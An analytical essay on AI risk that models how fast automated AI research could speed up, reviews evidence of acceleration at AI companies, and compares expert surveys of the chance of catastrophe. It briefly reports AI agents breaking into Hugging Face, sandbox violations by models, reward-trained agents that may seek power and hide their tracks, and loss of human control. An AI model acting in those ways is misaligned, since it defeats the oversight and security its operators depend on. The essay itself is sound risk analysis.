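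In that case, he thinks, six months could bring more progress in AI methods than the years since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence. Developers now train agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach them to seek power and hide their tracks. He thinks the recent incidents show that this worry is not just theoretical. An intelligence explosion would make alignment harder and leave less time to work on it. He expects that without much better alignment, people will permanently lose control of superintelligent systems, and then "most people could die".

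Christiano puts the risk at 15% over the next three years. He used to be known as one of the more optimistic alignment researchers, so his alarm is more informative than another warning from a lifelong pessimist. But his argument, like Carlsmith's, depends on a series of steps, and the pace it predicts depends on how strong the loop is.

### A simple model of the loop

*Software quality* is how much useful work a company's AI can do with a fixed number of chips. Suppose AI does all the research, so research effort per month grows in line with quality. Suppose also that each doubling of the total research effort so far yields r doublings of quality. A low r means ideas are quickly getting harder to find.

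To double quality, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the improved researchers supply that effort twice as fast. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 2, a doubling needs about 1.41 times as much effort as the previous one and takes only 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings multiply quality by about a thousand.

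| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7 years | 320 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At r = 2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which is impossible, so progress would have to hit some physical limit first.

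Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) use a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In their model, ten doublings take 15 months if r is 3.6 and about 9,000 years if r is 0.4. The estimates rely on past progress in software that people wrote, and nobody has yet observed a company where AI does all the research.

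Christiano's scenario is faster than any row in the table. To fit ten doublings into six months, the first would have to take less than two months at r = 2, or about one month at r = 1.2. Full automation might make the first doubling that fast, because a company could suddenly run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. So his scenario requires a large initial jump in research effort as well as a high enough r.

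### Whether computing power would stop the loop

The model treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so a thousand of them may spend most of their time waiting for chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) accepts that computing power limits progress and may do so more as other obstacles disappear. It also reports that new security rules in August cut the computing power used for one set of training work on OpenAI's Astra model by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips.

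A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important, so quadrupling the thinking alone only doubles research output, and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of quality then speeds up research by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. Ten doublings take 60 months instead of 20 at r = 2, and about 210 months instead of 38 at r = 1.2.

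This version is probably too pessimistic, because AI companies are buying chips as fast as they can and better researchers might learn more from each experiment. An estimate of r that credits all past progress to researchers' effort is too high for a loop with fixed chips, because past researchers had more computing power each year as well as more colleagues.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined data from four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, researchers' labour could easily substitute for computing power. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, it could not, and limited computing power would slow the feedback loop of AI improving AI. It may be impossible to answer the question with data from before automation.

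### How fast AI is progressing

The best-known measure of the pace of progress comes from METR, the organisation that helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR researchers, rates tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast episode with one of those researchers, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means that the model completes about half of the test tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, not that it can work for that long or could replace an employee for an afternoon.

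METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on later data, puts the doubling time for models since 2024 at about three and a half months, or a tenfold increase per year. In two years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slower pace and about 116 hours at the faster one. According to the commentary, the pace might fall back to a seven-month doubling by the end of 2026.

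The tasks are mostly software engineering, in which AI is unusually strong. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how readily people treat the upward curve as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, though the curve measures far less than that. The measure is also becoming less useful. METR's latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

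#### What forecasters expected

In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel survey asked experts and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records of prediction) how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. This is a stricter test than 50% success, and the record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which was most of the predicted increase with more than seven months of the year left.

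The median expert also gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at this standard by 2030, while the median superforecaster's date was 2028. If the horizon grew from the May result at the old, slower pace, doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours early in 2027. That extrapolation could be wrong, because Mythos Preview was a large jump and smaller ones may follow.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. The research institute Epoch AI checked 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Most of these people already expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for tests of open-ended machine learning and hard mathematics. They expected 88% on a well-known programming test, and the best model scored 81%. They were further off on security competitions, predicting 62% when AI reached 82%.

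The expert panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take much longer. It defined AGI as AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and that if so, it would probably happen around 2050. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's much earlier date only about a 6% chance.

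These dates are hard to reconcile with Christiano's view, even though he is predicting the automation of AI research, not of every office job. If automated researchers could make a decade's progress in six months, they should be able to automate the other jobs before 2050. The median expert on the panel must therefore expect full automation to come much later than Christiano does, or expect a weaker loop. The panel also answered before the autumn results.

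### Whether progress is speeding up

The most thorough attempt to measure acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on models, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a plausible range from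 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

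The finding's main weakness is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. The figure of 1.9 also depends on how METR analysed the data, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

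Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer, so people who see only public models may miss it. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

#### The problem of the scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to every such index, arguing that no measure of AI has units of constant size, as temperature does in degrees Celsius. The step from 140 to 150 on an index may be a bigger or smaller advance than the step from 130 to 140. METR's time horizon has the same problem. If it doubles every seven months, progress is steady on a scale that counts doublings and accelerating on one that counts hours.

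The objection makes "twice as fast" less precise than it sounds, but it doesn't explain why the index began to rise faster in late 2025, unless a point became easier to gain at about the same time. Saturated benchmarks could distort the scores in either direction. A company's own records of how long it takes to find each improvement would be better evidence, but Anthropic withheld this kind of data.

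#### What a doubling would imply

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if METR's assessment is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. She reasons that an AI model's ability depends on both computing power and the efficiency of the methods used to develop it. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she estimates that labour has sped up about tenfold.

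Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which seems to support her, but another of the company's measurements fits less well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Even if that 26% had taken no time, researchers would have become only 1.35 times as fast. To become ten times as fast, they would also have had to do the remaining work more than seven times as fast with Claude's help. That is possible, but showing it would require much better evidence than staff impressions.

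Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred a speed-up of more than twofold from an eightfold increase since 2021–2024 in the amount of code Anthropic's staff added per day, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In spring, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.6. A controlled experiment would be better, but METR (2026) found that a growing number of programmers refuse to participate because they might have to work without AI.

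#### What the companies report

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company called it plausible that it had already passed that mark, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

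In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast by a company that was trying to attract investors, and METR's measurement is better evidence of what has already happened.

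According to OpenAI figures reported by The Rundown AI, AI agents are completing a larger share of the research tasks people give them without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers may also have learned to delegate more suitable tasks, which would raise these rates even if the agents had not improved.

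The agents' performance is very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers still complain about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that an OpenAI agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction, and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

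Google DeepMind is the main counterexample. Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reports that in October the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to extra computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior company leader, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

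The two statements may not conflict, since AI could be doing much of the work while overall progress continues at its old rate. Things may also have changed in the autumn. Either way, Google's steady index is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's acceleration applies to the whole industry, and so is METR's lower figure for all developers.

It is also unclear how long any acceleration will last. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. But one year of faster progress is too short to show whether the loop can sustain itself (r above 1), because even a loop that cannot would produce an initial burst when AI first became useful for research.

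### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against expecting a sudden transformation. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and under human control.

They argue that talk of AI progress lumps together several processes that move at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations slowly change how they work to get the benefit. A better model speeds up only the early steps. When factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little at first. The big gains came almost forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their factories around electricity and trained people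 to work in them.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because people demand evidence that a system is safe, often after bad experiences. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis in American hospitals turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmarks show how useful a system is. Passing the bar exam does not show that an AI can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Slow adoption can also slow invention, because developers learn from real use. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, had to collect years of experience on public roads.

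For similar reasons, they reject the idea that superintelligence would escape all human control. They think people's power comes more from technology than from raw intelligence, and that people can use AI to extend it. They expect companies to keep AI in check with audits, monitoring and limits on what it can access, and expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. In their view, giving a system great power before it has proved reliable in smaller roles would be an ordinary, avoidable business mistake.

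Critics replied that hundreds of millions of people had started using chatbots within a few years. In a follow-up guide in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that giving people access to a tool quickly is different from changing how they work. They also stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later they wrote an article for the magazine *Asterisk* with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence. Both sides agreed that very strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one is close.

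Their argument is strong for hospitals, courts and factories, and it is a good reason to doubt forecasts in which AI runs the physical economy within a few years. Extinction would require something like that. But revenue has grown faster than they might have expected. Epoch AI found that forecasters predicted combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put growth in early 2026 at eightfold per year. Revenue measures what customers spend, however, not whether they have reorganised their work.

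The argument is much weaker inside AI companies, where the feedback loop would run. These companies do not need a regulator's permission to use their own agents, and their staff know the technology better than anyone. OpenAI's median researcher used about $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. Some risks also do not depend on adoption. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that no customer had ever used.

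### Whether safety work can keep pace

AI could also speed up safety research. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for automating research, since an automated researcher could work on alignment and defences. But the same report says OpenAI "cannot assume" that safety will keep pace, and adds that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down.

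Safety research may benefit less from automation than other AI research, because its results are harder to check. METR found acceleration on well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether an agent has succeeded. A programmer can measure within hours whether a change makes a model faster, but a researcher who tries to make a model trustworthy may not learn whether it worked until the model has an opportunity to do harm. Even in mathematics, where wrong answers are easier to detect than in safety research, OpenAI had to withdraw three AI-written manuscripts and revise fourteen others the day after it released a large batch in October.

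Some safety work also takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Suppose a company replaces its models every year and outside investigators need six months to study a new one. The investigators finish six months before the model is replaced. If the pace of progress doubles and the company replaces its models every six months, they finish just as the model goes out of date. Courts, parliaments and standards bodies take even longer than the investigators.

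But developers have fixed some problems quickly. Anthropic sharply reduced its models' sandbox violations in tests within months. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it improved its controls. These cases show that companies can respond to failures they have seen and measured. Christiano fears failures that appear in systems far more capable than any people have studied, with only weeks between one generation and the next.

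There is no widely accepted measure of safety progress comparable to the benchmark index that METR analysed, so it is hard to tell whether safety is falling behind, or by how much. Outsiders could at least track what share of companies' computing power goes to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment halfway through.

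## How likely experts think catastrophe is

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from almost zero to 99.99%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what counts as a catastrophe, what period the estimate covers, who answers, and whether they give a percentage or odds. Experts still disagree after accounting for these differences. Surveys can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting whether humanity will survive a new technology. They do show that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few famous scientists, although most researchers put other worries first.

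### The 5% figure

The most quoted number comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in October 2023 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years later. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, according to its *FAQ*. It paid respondents $50, and 15% of those it contacted took part.

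Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is almost the same thing as an existential catastrophe. Each of them saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random:

| Cause and period in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |
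| People's inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% |

The question covered both human extinction and disempowerment that leaves everyone alive, but headlines reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts doesn't know how respondents divided their probability between the two, but sees some evidence that they gave only a small part of it to literal extinction.

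The third answer is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. In surveys like this, a difference between 5% and 10% doesn't mean much.

Researchers also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 people answered the first version. Their mean answer was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Even when most people think the risk is small, a few very worried people can pull the mean up to about three times the median. For example, if ten people answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean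 is 15.8%.

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. These answers are consistent, since someone can expect AI to turn out well and still see a 10% chance of disaster.

AI Impacts got a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in 2016 and 2022 as well. The median did not move after ChatGPT appeared, which is strange given how much ChatGPT changed the minds of people like Bengio. This may be because most of the questions had no deadline, so a researcher could decide that dangerous AI would come sooner without thinking it more likely overall. Or 5% may be what people say when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it.

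### Whether the survey exaggerates concern

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer. If half of those who did answer put the risk at 5% or more, they make up only about 7.5% of everyone contacted, and in principle all the others could think the risk is negligible.

AI Impacts has good reasons to doubt that people worried about AI were more likely to respond to its survey. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Around 95% of people who started the survey finished it, so few quit over the questions about extinction. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they had no special reason to take part. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates than others but were less likely to respond, which would bias the result downwards.

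This is fairly convincing evidence that worried people were not heavily overrepresented in the survey. But it also makes the number less useful as a forecast, because if researchers who have barely considered the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the answer is probably based on little careful analysis.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in doom. Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.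 He also doubted that respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that would do so.

His point about assumptions doesn't affect the three questions in the table, because they ask only about future advances, and a researcher who thinks superhuman machines are impossible could answer 0%. His point does apply to a separate question about how good or bad such machines would be, where the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5%. In response to the criticism that the survey is slanted, AI Impacts says that half the respondents considered everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

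Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. That criticism is fair for two of the questions. The third briefly gave a cause, and respondents gave a higher estimate.

AI Impacts accepts much of Dietterich's last point. It says there is little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable, and that more dedicated analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers. It still thinks the numbers are worth having, because they disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and because governments have to guess about the future anyway when they decide whether to rush or regulate a technology. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether publishing the forecasts does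 more good than harm, rather than how accurate they are. The survey is good evidence of how researchers answer when asked for a probability, but their answers are poor evidence of the actual probability.

### Why only 3% name it as their main worry

A larger survey seems to contradict the first. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026), reports usable answers collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. They sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, and only 3% of respondents named existential risk.

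| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Lost jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

No single worry dominated the answers, so the 3% for extinction is not as small as it sounds. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted alignment and control as a separate category, although most people who fear extinction expect it to result from failures of alignment or control. Together, the two categories make up as much as 7% of the answers, about the same share as worries about jobs.

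The 3% and 5% figures are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe, and all are certain that it will spread misinformation. Their median estimate of existential risk would be 5%, but if asked to name one worry, they might all choose misinformation. So the 97% of researchers who didn't name existential risk in the London survey don't necessarily dismiss it. AI Impacts' survey, meanwhile, doesn't show that researchers spend much time thinking about it.

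The results are still in some tension. A 5% chance of losing all eight billion people means 400 million deaths on average, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. Anyone who took that figure literally and ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction first. Researchers may discount extinction because it seems distant or because they can do little about it, or they may be thinking mostly of disempowerment. Many of them are probably also not very confident in their 5% estimate.

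The two teams also disagree about method. O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts criticises the London survey's response rate, which it puts at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The teams count responses differently. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% are in the final data. AI Impacts had a higher response rate than any of these. The London team did not pay respondents, so people with strong opinions may have been more willing to write about them.

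### What counts as a catastrophe

Some estimates are much higher because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems that have dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, developing weapons or copying themselves. The figure for competition between developers was 16.6%.

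The experts also considered a scenario with practical safety measures, in which five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. None of the 24 fell to 5% or below. The drop from 18 risks above 10% to five may therefore overstate how effective the experts thought the measures would be, since a risk that went from 11% to 9% would count toward it.

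In this study, an outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others. An AI failure as expensive as Hurricane Katrina would meet it. The figures are also averages, so a few very high answers can raise them.

A rough calculation suggests that people should not take these numbers at face value. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a separate catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The true total must be lower because the categories overlap. An AI-designed disease, for example, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. But even a much lower total would mean that the experts thought disaster soon was more likely than most other groups do. Saeri and colleagues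 say that the figures reflect beliefs rather than tested frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The study is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating how likely each one is.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also forecast losses from cybercrime, used a far higher threshold. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its members how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. That is over 800 million deaths. The median expert answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030:

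| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each column assumes its own scenario, so neither is an overall forecast. Someone who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, and otherwise expected slow progress, would get an overall risk of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4% by 2100. Two people who agree about everything else can differ fivefold in their risk estimates because one expects slow progress and the other rapid progress. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

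The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both saw a one-in-four chance that such a disaster, if it did happen, would come by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by that year on the experts' estimates.

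The panel's forecast is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study. The panel gave about a 16% chance that all AI risks together would lead to a disaster, defined by the same financial threshold as in the Delphi study and a far lower death threshold. The Delphi experts gave higher probabilities to single categories of risk. This is partly because they could count damage to democracy and other intangible harm, and probably partly because of the use of averages. The panel's figures are easier to interpret because people can check in 2031 whether such a disaster has happened.

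### Who answers

People who work on AI safety give the highest estimates of any group. In February 2026, 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not specify AI as the cause, although the survey was mainly about AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

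The 2023 report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting competition, gives lower estimates. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at about 3%, and superforecasters put it at roughly a tenth of that.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% |
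| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 0.3% |

The top and bottom rows differ partly because some estimates count disempowerment, but selection probably matters more. People who find the arguments for extinction convincing are much more likely to make a career of preventing it, so a survey of safety leaders partly reflects the beliefs that drew them to the field. They also know the arguments better than most people. Superforecasters have proven judgement but usually know less about AI, and their record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a few years, often with past cases to learn from. They have also sometimes underestimated AI. For example, the May result for Mythos Preview nearly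 reached their median forecast for the end of 2026. This is only a small reason to doubt their low estimates, because AI can progress faster than expected without causing extinction.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence that experts may disagree because one side has not heard the other's arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111 AI experts, a response rate of 10%. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and another that saw future AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% of the whole sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

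Field concludes that people who want to explain AI safety should start with its basic concepts. But lack of concern could also cause unfamiliarity, because people who find a subject implausible don't read much about it. The tournament is a better test of whether learning about the risks changes people's minds. Its organisers gave participants months to discuss the risks and rewarded them for persuasive arguments. Ignorance may explain some experts' lack of concern, but the specialists and superforecasters still disagreed after these discussions, and neither group changed the other's views much.

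In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". This is a weak statement, and 43% of the experts agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must have agreed with both. A researcher can consistently hold both views by thinking that the risk deserves some attention but less than it gets, and both sides of the public debate could claim that researcher as a supporter.

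### Percentages and odds

The same tournament's report contains the largest known effect of wording. When the organisers asked one group of people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they asked for it in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike.

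In a population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million deaths on average, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government might reorganise its economy to prevent the first and ignore the second. The tenfold gap between the tournament's specialists and superforecasters looks small by comparison. Even a 0.3% chance would mean 24 million deaths on average.

There are at least two explanations. A percentage scale may encourage people to choose whole numbers between 0 and 100, so those who mean "extremely unlikely" give a number that is much too high. Or the examples may have led people to answer much too low by suggesting that extinction is about as unlikely as being struck by lightning.

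AI Impacts doubts that this problem affects its survey much. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also answered well above 5%, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny risk. If researchers were confused about small numbers, those who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower estimates, but their answers were similar or slightly higher.

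These are good replies to the idea that everyone who answers 5% really believes the chance is one in a million. But it is suspicious that a group asked about extinction from any cause gave the same 5% as AI researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI. People may often say 5% to mean "unlikely but serious". AI Impacts knows of only one study that has found the effect, which is too little evidence to rely on heavily. Asking AI researchers the question in both forms would be an easy test.

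### Personal estimates

Individual scientists' numbers get more attention than surveys, usually without their definitions. Axios collected several in September 2026.

| Person | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Before September 2026 | Existential catastrophe | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
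| Geoffrey Hinton | Before September 2026 | Human extinction | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within three years | 15% |
| Yann LeCun | Before September 2026 | Doom, without a definition | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

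The order of the table is misleading because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's figure is lower than Amodei's, but it is for everyone dying within ten years, while Amodei's also covers the many less extreme ways things could go very badly. Christiano's 4% may be the most alarming figure apart from Yampolskiy's, because it covers a single year. If the risk stayed at 4% a year for a decade, the total would be about 34%.

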